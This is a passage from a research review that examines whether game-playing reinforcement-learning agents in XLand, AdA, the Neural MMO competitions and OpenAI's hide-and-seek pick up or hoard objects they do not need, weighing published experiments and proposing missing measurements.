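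One game about lines of sight is weak support for that conclusion. The apparent domination might not require any action against the opponent. A barely trained opponent may wander off or face a wall, and so fail to see the pyramid without anyone stopping it. The stronger agent only has to look at the pyramid and find, or create, a clear line between one pair of objects. To check whether it tried to block the opponent's view, a researcher could count how often it tagged or obstructed the opponent. None of the options involves holding anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the agents tend to acquire objects.

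Hide and seek, the remaining experiment with the checkpoints, also used 1,000 worlds. The agents improved in both roles, even though they had not trained on the game. Neither player's goal mentions an object, so the researchers could have counted needless pickups here. They instead measured how well each role did and described how the agents moved. Later in training, the seeker followed its opponent closely, and the hider moved away from the seeker and often up a ramp.

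### Changing the goal in mid-episode

The goal-switch test measures whether the agent keeps pursuing a goal after it has been replaced. During training, an agent's goal never changed within an episode. Stooke and colleagues selected 500 test tasks whose goals consisted of a single predicate, and extended the episodes to one and a half times their normal length, or 1,350 timesteps. They gave the agent one goal for the first 450 timesteps, then switched it to a different goal and scored only the remaining 900. The co-players stood still throughout.

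For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent with its memory erased at the moment of the switch, as if the episode had just begun. The two scores were almost identical, so having pursued the old goal did not hinder the agent in pursuing the new one.

This is good evidence that the agent doesn't persist with an old goal. If it had held on to a purple sphere after its goal changed to putting a yellow cube on a grey floor, its score should have dropped. The result is much weaker evidence about habits from training, because those are stored in the network's weights, and erasing the agent's memory doesn't change the weights. If the agent tended to pick up nearby objects whatever its goal, it would do so with or without its memory, and the two scores would still match.

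A short delay, such as ten timesteps spent putting down an object from the first goal, would also barely affect the score. If the new goal was to see something, the agent might not need to put the object down at all.

Stooke and colleagues attribute the result partly to the network's design. Its memory of the episode does not depend on the goal, so the agent can apply a new goal to the same memory. An agent whose memory was shaped by its old goal might do worse on this test, so the result may not extend to other designs.

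### What the network represents about holding

The researchers looked for signs of holding in the internal activity of the agent's network. They used a Kohonen network, which arranges snapshots of activity on a flat map so that similar ones land close together, and checked whether snapshots taken while the agent was holding something clustered in particular parts of the map.

Stooke and colleagues found information about holding in the network's memory and again in the output of the goal-attention module. It was absent from the part that encodes the goal, as expected, since a goal does not specify what the agent is currently holding. Because the information was still present at the later stage, they infer that the agent probably uses it to choose actions or predict reward.

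It is unsurprising that the network has this information, because its inputs include a flag for whether the agent is holding something, the distance to the held object, and the force on it. An agent that needs to put a cube down also has to register that it is carrying one. So the finding does not show that the agent valued holding, or that it held things without a reason. A more informative analysis would take moments when the goal involves no object and compare the agent's estimates of future reward when it is holding something and when it is not. Consistently higher estimates while holding would suggest that the network had come to associate holding with reward in general.

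The network also represented whether the agent was currently in a rewarding state, but not the state of every relation in its goal. It seemed to track mainly the relations in the option the agent was pursuing. An agent that ignores the unused parts of its goal may well ignore objects that the goal never mentions. But this is an inference from the network's activity, and the agent could still pick such objects up.

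### The count that is missing

None of these results shows how often agents held objects they did not need. The hand-written tasks could have been used to measure this. One of them, Stay Where You Spawn, seems from its name to ask the agent only to remain where it starts. If so, any object the agent picked up there would be unnecessary.

The paper marks this task only as a success. In its list of hand-written tasks, a tick means the agent's return was above zero, which takes a single rewarded timestep. If the agent starts in a rewarding state, it can earn the tick before doing anything. It would still get the tick if it then left, collected a cube and carried it for the rest of the episode.

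The same problem affects Choose Wisely, a task for two or three players in which each player can earn reward by holding any one of three cubes that no other player is holding. The list reports only that the agent scored in both versions. A record of which cube each agent chose, and whether another player already had it, would have shown how often agents took objects from others when free ones were available, and would have helped explain the theft of the yellow sphere in the rock-paper-scissors game.

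### What forum readers inferred in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI timelines, shared DeepMind's announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). He called the system "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", meaning an early proof of concept that larger versions would soon overtake. *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization* recounts that the attention the result received led to discussion of AI timelines and comparisons with GPT. The probe-task results cannot settle such a forecast, but they can be compared with claims about behaviour in some comments under Kokotajlo's post.

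One commenter thought that in some tasks the agent was just trying vaguely relevant things at random until it reached the goal, and that it was good at recognising success but poor at planning. The cube puzzle fits this view well, since the agent needed around 50 seconds of shuffling to find an arrangement that a person could work out in advance. The failures on tasks that needed more than one ramp fit it too.

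Another commenter was more impressed. They argued that the agent had learned to move appropriate objects around until something worked, to do this when it had no better idea, and to stop as soon as it succeeded. They described this as a toolbox of strategies that the agent could apply flexibly. The evidence for stopping is fairly good, because the agent stopped in the cube puzzle and its network represents being in a rewarding state. For acquisitive habits, the claim that matters is that the agent did this only when it had no better idea, and nobody had the data to support it. If it is right, agents should seldom touch irrelevant objects in easy tasks and should handle many more in hard ones. The paper's case studies offer little evidence about easy tasks. In two of them, the ramp and the cube puzzle, the agent was stuck. In the third, it could put a black pyramid on an orange floor from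 the start, and it switched to a better option when it saw a yellow sphere. The description mentions it handling only the pyramid, which its goal called for. That fits the commenter's claim, but it is a single episode.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah also expected the agents to fail outside XLand unless the new environment looked very similar. The gap tasks support his rule that agents generalise mainly across features that varied in training, because training never included a place with no way out. The improvised ramp is a partial exception, because the agent used a slab as a ramp, somewhat by luck, even though training worlds never required one.

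Shah's rule also helps explain the tagging. Co-players' goals varied widely in training, but the agent could not see them, so it had limited means of learning to tag only the players who meant to obstruct it. In Stop Rolling, the relevant condition was part of the agent's own goal, and the agent let go of the sphere.

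## AdA: whether an agent that can adapt drops a behaviour that does not work

The 2021 XLand agents did not receive their reward as an input, so they had little chance of learning during a test that an action was useless. In 2023 DeepMind introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which does receive its reward and attempts the same task several times while remembering its earlier attempts. It can therefore learn that picking up a certain object ruins an attempt, and leave the object alone next time. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdA's scores rise steeply over repeated attempts at unseen tasks, which shows that it can correct mistakes. But a habit left over from training would show most clearly in the first attempt, and there is much less evidence about that.

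### Repeated trials and hidden rules

AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which lets the agent use a stored record of earlier steps when choosing an action. Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, apart from the direction the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory. Episodes had up to six trials in training and up to 13 in tests. The network's weights do not change during a test, so any improvement between trials must come from what the agent remembers.

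The tasks come from XLand 2.0, which adds production rules to the original game. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube whenever the two come near each other. A condition can also be that a player holds an object, so picking something up may transform or destroy it. Some tasks show the player these rules, while others hide some or all of them.

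During training, the agent could fail a task by handling objects carelessly. The task generator chose a goal, added a chain of one to four rules that led to the objects the goal required, and scattered up to ten distractor objects around the world. It then added dead-end rules, which used up needed objects or distractors and produced only more distractors. Triggering one could put the goal out of reach for the rest of the trial. Bauer and colleagues explain that these rules put pressure on the agent to avoid "indiscriminately triggering" everything. In the 2021 tasks, an unnecessary pickup often wasted a few timesteps at most, but in XLand 2.0 it could leave the agent with no reward.

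### A task with a dead end

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA earns reward for holding a black cube, but the world contains no black cube at the start. Two hidden rules apply. If A, B and C stand for the objects involved, the rules are:

touching(A, B) → black cube

touching(C, B) → nothing

Bringing A and B together makes the cube. Bringing C and B together destroys both, so the agent cannot make the cube until the world resets. The layout makes the task harder because it limits visibility and has drops that the agent cannot climb back up.

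A dead end in the first trial is not evidence of a bad habit, because the agent cannot yet know which pair is right. If it combined the three objects at random until something happened, it would make the cube half the time and destroy B the other half. The relevant evidence is what it does in later trials. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, AdA hit the dead end in its first trial and scored 0. It scored 13 in the second trial, when it found the solution, and 16 in the third, when it reached the cube more efficiently. An agent that always combined C with B would have scored 0 every time.

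The example is a single episode, but AdA's average score on this task also rose with more trials. By the eighth trial, it was close to the score of a copy of AdA given extra training on the hand-written tasks. AdA can evidently drop a behaviour that leaves it with no reward. This task does not test whether it also drops one that reduces its reward only slightly, such as picking up a spare pyramid on the way to the right objects.

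### Scores over trials, and the comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as its training tasks, after checking that none had the same combination of goal and rules as a training task. They divided AdA's reward on each task by the highest reward earned by a copy that had extra training on the test tasks, so a score of 1 is roughly the best an agent of this kind can do.

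| Result on 1,000 held-out tasks | First trial | 13th trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks in the first trial, and more trials improved its score on over 80% of them. Its scores on the harder tasks depended on practice. The 20th-percentile row shows that AdA scored 0.04 or less at first on a fifth of the tasks.

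The researchers also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. People remember earlier tests, so each person attempted each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials. The median score rose with practice for both AdA and the people, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did. Some players complained of lag, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each side improved than of which played better.

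People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. The preprint of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) names Spacer Tool, in which the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. A copy of AdA with extra training on these tasks failed too, and a human demonstration did not help, so AdA more likely lacked this skill than had a habit of lifting, although nearly all its training tasks required lifting. Bauer and colleagues point out that using one object to move another was extremely rare in training. AdA solved some tasks that people could not, including one that required handling eight objects delicately on a high plateau.

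### The first trial

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many objects AdA handled in its first trial, or how many of those interactions were unnecessary. The published scores cannot substitute for these counts, because both sensible experiments and an acquisitive habit can lower a first-trial score.

Two of the hand-written tasks could have provided the missing count. In Don't Act, the agent earns reward from the start in a world with two objects. Lifting or touching either object destroys it and ends the reward. An agent with a strong tendency to pick things up would do badly here, and AdA observes its reward as it arrives, which is good reason to leave everything alone. Bauer and colleagues plot AdA's total reward on this task but do not discuss it, and they do not separate deliberate pickups from accidental bumps.

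The other task is Push, Don't Lift, in which any object vanishes when lifted and the agent must push cubes with its body. The agent cannot see this rule, so lifting one object is a reasonable experiment, but each further lift is harder to justify. A count of lifts within each trial would show how quickly AdA stops lifting objects, a method that worked in nearly all its training, but here too the published result is a graph of reward.

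On the 1,000 held-out tasks, AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, although it could see how many remained. An agent that handles objects to gain information should be willing to give up some early reward when it has seven more trials to use what it learns. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's approach may be the best one for these tasks, or that training may have favoured immediate reward. Either way, AdA seems to explore about as much when the information will be useful later as when it won't. The scores are what one would expect from a fixed exploratory habit, although AdA could also have behaved differently in the two cases and scored the same.

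DeepMind trained a separate version of AdA for two players, but the players always had the same goal. This version therefore does not test whether an agent takes objects from rivals when it does not need them.

### A bias that a demonstration corrected

AdA showed one tendency that appears to have come from training. Two of the hand-written tasks use the same world, with a yellow cube to the right and a black cube to the left, and differ only in which cube the agent has to find. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube, and a map of its path shows it heading for the black one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prefer either black cubes or objects on its left.

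This is the closest the paper comes to measuring a habit, because the two tasks are almost matched controls. Swapping the cubes would have shown whether colour or position mattered. But the bias concerns which object the agent goes to, not whether it collects things it has no use for.

A demonstration corrected the bias. An expert controlled AdA's body in the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened, and in the second trial AdA went to the yellow cube. Its weights had not changed, so recent experience can override a learned tendency without removing it from the network.

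Demonstrations also help to explain why AdA handled so many objects. In one task, AdA had to bring together two objects of the same colour. It normally tried different objects until it found the right pair, but after a demonstration it went straight to that pair and earned a perfect score. The extra handling had apparently been a search for the solution. In tasks that required three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of the demonstrated steps and kept exploring.

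### What the ablations measured

Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and compared scores in the last trial.

| Component | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory design | Three designs with 76 million parameters each | The Transformer did best and a plain recurrent network worst; letting the recurrent network look back at past steps recovered most of the difference |
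| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 timesteps | Longer memory raised scores, especially on harder tasks |
| Task selection | Random tasks against two methods of choosing suitable ones | Both methods did far better than random choice |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters | Larger networks scored higher, especially after more trials |
| Number of tasks | 200 million against 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores |
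| Distillation (copying a trained teacher at first) | A network of 265 million parameters, with and without a teacher | It did worse than a network of 23 million without a teacher, and better with one |

Increasing the agent's size raised scores on later trials more than on the first. If the same holds for habits, a larger agent would correct a useless behaviour sooner but would not be much less likely to start with it. The variety of worlds also mattered, since networks above 42 million Transformer parameters scored lower than smaller ones when every task took place in one empty room. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, but a check with five runs found little variation between them. None of the comparisons counted needless interactions.

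How training tasks were chosen may have directly affected AdA's habits. One method compared AdA with a policy that did nothing, and could accept tasks in which AdA repeatedly scored worse than that policy. These tasks, which DeepMind's 2021 filter would normally have rejected, gave AdA practice at leaving things alone. The main AdA agent used the other method, prioritised level replay, which kept returning to tasks where the agent's predictions of reward in the last trial were most wrong. A pointless pickup that AdA made only in the first trial would not have brought a task back for more practice, although any reward AdA lost in that trial still counted in training.

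### Later testbeds

Researchers have since built faster, simpler worlds for this kind of training. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, trained agents on tens of millions of generated 2D physics puzzles and tested them on 74 hand-designed levels. The agents solved most of the small levels and fewer of the medium ones without further training, and made slow progress on the large ones. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red, so a useful behaviour never becomes pointless because the goal has changed. The generator also discards any level that can be solved by doing nothing, so the agents never practise leaving things alone.

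*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) introduced a flat grid version of XLand that also has object-changing rules. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses tasks from this testbed with 13 types of goal and 10 types of rule, including one that turns an object into another when the agent holds it. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the step limit. An unnecessary pickup therefore lowers the reward even when it triggers no rule, by an amount that depends on the limit. With the 256-step limit used on the larger grids, a four-step detour lowers the reward by only about 0.014.

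A small XLand-MiniGrid experiment comes close to the useless-key test. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to pick up a red ball on a grid that also held a useless green key. Episodes were limited to 32 steps, so a four-step detour would reduce the reward by about 0.11. On 64 new maps, an agent with memory succeeded in 95.0% of episodes, but the results do not include how often it picked up the key. A network of the same size without memory succeeded in 65.1%, or 91.7% when it was given the number of steps elapsed, so most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how many steps had passed. This explanation is less likely to apply to AdA, which receives the time left in each trial as an input.

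Reveron-Fonseca released every saved network, so other researchers could replay the episodes and count the keys. This key had no use in training either, so it resembles the stone more than the key in the invented maze test. Training the agents first on DoorKey, an *XLand-MiniGrid* task in which the agent needs a key to open a door, would match that test more closely.

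## The Neural MMO competitions: survival, gold and unseen tasks

Neural MMO, an open-source game built for reinforcement learning research, puts 128 agents on one map, compared with at most three in XLand. In the game, a weapon helps in any fight and gold can buy most things. Joseph Suarez, who created the game, ran four public competitions on it with partners. In the two held in 2022, every agent pursued the same fixed objective. In the 2023 competition, each agent received its own task, and most of the test tasks were new to it.

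### The game

*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used in 2023. Agents have to find food and water on procedurally generated maps to stay alive. They can also gather materials for ammunition, rations and potions, and fight one another with melee, ranged or magic attacks. They get armour and tools by defeating the game's scripted characters. Agents can trade 16 types of item, each in 10 quality levels, for gold on a map-wide market.

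The designers expected some agents to try to control territory. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) suggests that strong fighters could keep resource-rich areas for themselves, a strategy the rules allow but the paper did not measure. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, 2024), a doctoral thesis covering all the versions, reports that in early experiments agents trained in larger populations instead spread out to avoid competition.

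### The 2022 contests

In the first 2022 contest, held at the IJCAI conference, 16 teams of eight agents shared each map. A team could earn up to 21 points each for exploring, raising a skill, acquiring equipment and defeating players (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*). The scoring therefore rewarded acquisition directly, but only up to a limit. Once one agent had level 20 equipment, the team had all 21 equipment points. Anything its other seven agents acquired added nothing to that part of the score, though it could still help them defeat players.

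The second contest, at NeurIPS 2022, rewarded survival. The team that survived longest received 10 points, and those that died sooner received fewer. Teams also earned half a point for each agent they defeated, so a team that outlived the rest and defeated five agents scored 12.5 (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*).

Liu and colleagues also found that agents tended to keep weapons and potions rather than sell them. Because agents had limited carrying space, they had to sell some of their other supplies. This is a kind of hoarding, but weapons and potions help an agent stay alive, which was the objective.

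Both contests tested agents on new maps and against new opponents, but the objective stayed the same, so the results cannot show whether collecting weapons was a habit or a skill. Suárez and colleagues thought the broad survival objective had also encouraged a few dominant strategies, and they designed the 2023 version to measure how well agents could do new tasks.

### How the 2023 agents learned their tasks

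*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes each task as a predicate with arguments. The predicate is code that checks a condition, and the arguments fill in the details. For example, a predicate for equipping an item might take "hat" and "level 3" as its arguments. A language model converts the code into a list of numbers, which the agent's network receives as its task description. The organisers could describe a new task in the same way, without retraining the agent.

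There were 1,297 training tasks and 63 evaluation tasks. The two sets overlapped by 22.3% when the organisers compared predicates alone, and by 2.1% when the arguments also had to match. Exact repeats were therefore rare, whereas XLand's designers had excluded them altogether. Many evaluation tasks were deliberately hard, so agents probably failed some of them because they lacked the ability.

The rules on AIcrowd's contest page, *NeurIPS 2023*, allowed entrants to change the network, the learning algorithm and the reward, but not the training tasks or their order. An entrant could therefore reward an agent for collecting gold during training, whatever its task, although only completed tasks counted in the contest itself.

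### Scores alone and against rivals

Choe and colleagues tested each policy in two ways. In the preliminary round, one policy controlled all 128 agents on the map. In the final, nine policies each controlled 14 agents, and an untrained network controlled the remaining two. The table shows the percentage of evaluation tasks completed.

| Team | Alone | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru (co-winner) | 17.09 | 25.21 |
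| Yao Feng (co-winner) | 16.56 | 24.88 |
| Saidinesh | 10.65 | 12.56 |
| Mori | 8.84 | 10.61 |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14 | 10.07 |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98 | 6.39 |

The winners did better against rivals than against copies of themselves. In the preliminary round, each Takeru agent shared the map with 127 copies of itself, all equally good at fighting and finding resources. In the final, it faced 13 copies, 14 agents from the other co-winner, 98 from the seven lower-ranked policies and two untrained agents. This opposition was weaker overall, and Choe and colleagues note that strong opponents can get in the way of completing tasks. The maps also differed, with four in the preliminary round and 256 held-out maps in the final, so the opponents may not account for the whole improvement.

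Results in the 2022 contests also depended on the opponents. Chen and colleagues found that the winning IJCAI policy explored much more against weak opponents than against strong ones. Comparing how many items agents collect would require the same opponents in every condition, because an agent with weak rivals has more opportunity to collect them.

The scores also do not show how closely the agents followed their tasks. An agent that ignored its task and gathered and equipped whatever it found would still complete some tasks by luck. Giving agents the wrong task description and measuring how far their scores fell would help check this, but Choe and colleagues do not report such a test. Suarez's thesis lists acting on specific goals among the abilities that agents have shown in Neural MMO, but a completion rate of 25% does not establish how strongly the task guided them.

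### Long life and success

As a sanity check on the preliminary round, Choe and colleagues ranked 86 submissions by how long their agents lived on average and by how many tasks they completed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Policies whose agents lived longer tended to complete more tasks.

A dead agent cannot finish its task, and some tasks take a long time. One evaluation task is to stay alive for all 1,024 steps of the episode. A better-trained network is also likely to be better at both finding food and completing tasks, even if neither causes the other.

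None of this shows that the agents sought survival when it was useless to them. The correlation compares different policies, but a test for a survival habit would look at how a single policy behaves when its agents gain nothing by living longer. That situation seldom arose, since even the best policy in the preliminary round left about five in six tasks unfinished, which nearly always gave its agents a reason to stay alive.

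A better test would use a task that an agent can finish early, such as reaching a certain tile, and record whether the agent keeps eating, drinking and avoiding fights afterwards. The agent would also need some way to detect that it had finished. Takeru's team did not add a memory to its network, so an agent that had left the tile had no record of reaching it. Yao Feng's network had a memory and would be a better subject.

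### What the entrants rewarded

In the results paper, the five leading teams described quite different choices about which behaviour to reward and whether agents could give things away.

| Team | Rewards used in training, besides those for tasks | Giving items or gold |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | Exploration, meaning a wider range of events such as buying, selling and causing damage | Disabled |
| Yao Feng | Health, experience, defence, damage dealt and gold | Disabled |
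| Saidinesh | Kills, skill levels, harvesting, varied movement and giving | Rewarded |
| Mori | Health, events and exploration, plus death by mistake | Allowed |
| Jimyhzhu | The baseline's defaults | Allowed |

Training rewarded Yao Feng's agents for gaining gold whatever their task was, so if one held on to its gold during an unrelated task, this would not show that it had generalised a lesson from other tasks. The same goes for armour, which the defence reward encouraged. The designer built in these habits, but it would still be useful to know how strongly they persist on unseen tasks.

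The purpose of the gold reward was to discourage agents from buying useless items, so it was meant to reduce one kind of acquisition by encouraging another. It was proportional to the change in the agent's gold:

r = c(Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

Here Gₜ is the agent's gold at step t and c sets the size of the reward. Selling an item for 10 gold earns the agent a reward of 10c, and spending that gold later loses it 10c. Without discounting, the two cancel out. With a discount of 0.99 per step, spending the gold 100 steps later loses the agent about 3.7c as valued at the time of the sale, leaving a net gain of about 6.3c. The reward therefore encourages an agent to delay spending, as well as to avoid buying things it doesn't need.

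Both co-winning teams disabled the actions that let their agents give things away. Takeru's team reasoned that gifts were no help in a contest without teamwork, and Yao Feng considered them a poor choice in most cases. The absence of gifts therefore doesn't show that these agents were hoarding. They could still sell or use up what they had, so a fair measure of hoarding would count those actions.

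Saidinesh's agents earned a reward of 0.01 for harvesting an item and 0.03 for giving something to another player, so an agent could earn more by gathering an item and giving it away than by keeping it. The agents were rewarded for acquiring items but not for keeping them, and a count of pickups alone would not show this difference. The team came third, but it had also changed the network considerably, so its score does not show whether rewarding gifts helped.

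Mori's team meant to penalise death but made a sign error, so each agent earned 0.02 for dying. This gave agents little reason to seek death, because the same design deducted 0.005 for each point of health lost. Losing the last ten points deducted 0.05, which outweighed the bonus. Completing a task earned 3. If these agents tried to stay alive, the health and task rewards are enough to explain it.

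The organisers had shaped behaviour in a similar way for NeurIPS 2022, when they trained three kinds of opponent. Liu and colleagues describe first training a policy they called "reckless", using general rewards for skills such as attacking and gathering. From the same saved network, they added a reward to train a more cooperative policy and penalties to train a cautious one that never attacked stronger rivals first. A few added rewards or penalties changed how aggressive agents were in the same game.

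A researcher could test what agents learn from the tasks themselves by retraining Yao Feng's agent without the gold reward, using several random seeds, and comparing how much gold the two versions hold during tasks that don't involve money. Any difference would show the effect of the reward. If the version trained without the reward still held more gold than an untrained agent in the same situations, training on the tasks may have taught it to do so, although gold can be useful in many of them.

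### What the teams thought had helped

The teams also reported which changes had improved their agents. These reports amount to informal ablations, mostly without figures.

Takeru's team found that its agents did significantly better without the baseline's rewards for regaining health and moving in varied directions. The exploration reward helped with many kinds of task, especially by teaching agents to use gold. Yao Feng found none of the three rewards very useful. The two teams scored almost the same, so the value of a reward probably depends on the rest of the design. Yao Feng's own rewards for gold and combat may have taught some of the same skills.

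The baseline had a setting that reduced the harm some agents suffered from hunger and thirst, which kept them alive longer during training. The Takeru team found that this setting made agents more likely to die in the evaluation, where the protection was absent. A plausible explanation is that the agents had learned to forage too little and carried this habit into the evaluation, where food mattered more.

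Yao Feng noticed that agents often died after attacking neutral characters, which are scripted characters that are not initially hostile. Training alone had not stopped these attacks, possibly because the agents were rewarded for dealing damage or had not trained long enough to learn which fights to avoid. The team solved the problem by removing the option to attack neutral characters, so the final agent's restraint towards them is not evidence of what it learned.

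Random variation makes these comparisons less reliable. Mori's team observed that results depended on the random seed. When Choe and colleagues retrained the top five entries from scratch, Mori's entry did not quite match its original performance, which they attributed to unstable training. A change that seemed to help in one or two runs could therefore have done so by chance.

### What the unseen tasks asked for

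Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024), in *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, list all 63 evaluation tasks from the 2023 contest.

| Category | Number of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 44 | Equip a hat of level 3 or higher |
| Skills | 8 | Reach level 10 in fishing |
| Market | 5 | Hoard 100 gold |
| Combat | 3 | Kill 20 players |
| Exploration | 2 | Reach the tile at row 80, column 80 |
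| Survival | 1 | Stay alive for 1,024 steps |

Item and market tasks make up 49 of the 63 tasks, or 78%. Another five require skills, such as fishing and herbalism, that agents improve by gathering materials, bringing the total to 54, or 86%. An agent that collected everything it could find would do roughly the right thing on most tasks.

The other nine tasks involve fighting, exploring or staying alive. Weapons, armour and potions can help with all of these, so even here it is hard to call an extra item useless, whereas a key is useless to an agent in a maze with no locks.

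An agent that hoarded its potions and gold would fail five of the tasks, which make up only 8% of the evaluation. Four require it to consume 20 rations or potions, and one requires it to make 20 purchases. The published scores are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show whether agents failed these five more often than the others.

Choe, Sullivan and Suárez also use a score that gives the six categories equal weight. This reduces the share of item and market tasks from 78% of the score to a third, so an agent that can only collect things would score lower. But a needless purchase would still lower the score only if it hindered the task.

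### Counting needless acquisition in the released agents

Choe, Suárez and colleagues released the trained networks and code for the baseline and the top entries, so researchers could check them for needless acquisition without holding another contest. The game engine already records events such as gathering a resource.

The simplest experiment would run the same network with the same map, starting point and opponents, and change only its task. The agent would have to harvest arrows in one condition and reach the tile at row 80, column 80 in the other. If it gathers just as many arrows in both, either it has a habit of gathering them or it is ignoring its task description. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether changing the task affects the agent's other behaviour, such as where it goes.

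Arrows are still useful in a fight, so the experiment should also turn combat off. Choe, Sullivan and Suárez's Meta MMO, an extension of the game, lets researchers turn off combat and other systems. Weapons, armour and ammunition would then have little use in a task about reaching a tile. Turning off combat would also remove one reason to collect fishing rods and pickaxes, which can add to an agent's defence when equipped.

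The agent would also need to recognize that combat was off. Meta MMO's networks receive a signal showing which systems are on, but whenever they trained with items, combat was on too. They might therefore keep collecting weapons in a world without combat only because they had never learned what the signal meant for items. A fairer version would first train agents in some worlds with combat and some without, then test them on new tasks.

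A tutorial on designing training tasks in the Neural MMO documentation includes a task that would penalize hoarding. It rewards an agent for having two, four or eight free inventory spaces after 500 steps. The inventory has 12 spaces, so the hardest version lets the agent fill only four. The agent can still keep itself alive, because food and water taken directly from the map do not use any space. A researcher should record what the agent carries throughout, because one that hoarded for 499 steps and then emptied its inventory would also succeed. Practice tasks would again be important, since an agent that has never been rewarded for free space might not understand the description.

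The final of the 2023 contest ran 1,800 episodes with 14 agents per policy, which gives about 400 attempts at each task. If those attempts were independent, a researcher could estimate the share of agents that bought an unnecessary item to within about 5 percentage points. The real margin would be wider because agents in the same episode share a map and affect one another.

No published study appears to have made this count with the released networks. In *Syllabus*, Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) used Neural MMO to test methods for choosing which tasks an agent should practise. They found that popular methods worked much less well in complex games than in the games the methods' designers had used. They studied how well agents learn, but did not look at what agents collect unnecessarily.

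Choe, Sullivan and Suárez trained one network on several short games and observed how its agents behaved in two of them. Teammates spread out to forage in a game where they needed food and water, but stayed in a tight group to fight in a game where they didn't. This suggests that the network did not keep spreading its agents out to forage when there was nothing to gain from it. However, the network had trained on both games, which also differed in their objectives, map sizes and team sizes. Turning off food and water changed what the agents could gather as well as what they needed, so the observation doesn't show whether they would have ignored food that was available but useless.

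## Hide-and-seek: whether grabbing and locking objects helped in new tasks

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to carry boxes and ramps and lock them in place so rivals couldn't move them, although they were never directly rewarded for handling objects. The researchers then trained the same agents on five new tasks to see whether this experience helped. This tested how the experience affected further learning, whereas XLand's agents played their own version of hide and seek with no further training.

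### How the agents came to grab and lock things

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and randomly generated rooms. At each timestep, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if the seekers can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. At the start, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to rearrange the arena. Agents can grab an object and move it, or lock it in place so that the other team cannot move it.

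OpenAI's blog post *emergent tool use* stresses that the agents had no direct incentive to touch objects. Grabbing and locking began as instrumental goals, useful because the teams were competing. After about 25 million episodes, hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. After the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, the hiders began locking the boxes before the seekers could get to them, so by the end they were controlling objects partly to keep the seekers from using them.

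Hide-and-seek scores are hard to interpret because they can stay level whether both teams are improving or both have stalled. OpenAI also considered counts of object movement ambiguous. The researchers therefore proposed measuring skill by how well agents learned a fixed set of other tasks.

### The five tasks

The tasks use the same actions, observations and kinds of object as the game, but there is no opposing team.

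In Object Counting, the agent cannot move. It watches six boxes slide left or right until a wall hides them, and has to report how many went each way.

Two tasks require locking. In Lock and Return, the agent searches six rooms for a single box, locks it and goes back to its starting point. In Sequential Lock, four boxes lie in three rooms without doors, and the agent has to use ramps to get between rooms. The boxes can be locked only in a particular order, which the agent has to discover by trial and error.

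The remaining two tasks require moving boxes. In Construction From Blueprint, the agent has eight boxes and must put one on each of one to four marked sites. In Shelter Construction, it must enclose a fixed cylinder using three long boxes and five cubes. Locking is not part of the goal in either task, though it could keep a box from getting knocked out of position.

Baker and colleagues compared the hide-and-seek agent with one that started from random weights and one trained on curiosity, which was rewarded for reaching states it had seldom visited. The curiosity-trained agent is a useful comparison because it had also handled many objects, but with no rival to keep them from. OpenAI describes it as moving objects around in a seemingly undirected way.

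| Task | Is grabbing useful? | Is locking useful? | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Impossible | Impossible | Slightly worse than the curious agent |
| Lock and Return | No | Required | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential Lock | Possibly, to move ramps | Required | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction From Blueprint | Yes | Only to secure a box | Slightly better than both others |
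| Shelter Construction | Yes | Only to secure a box | Same final reward as the agent trained from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

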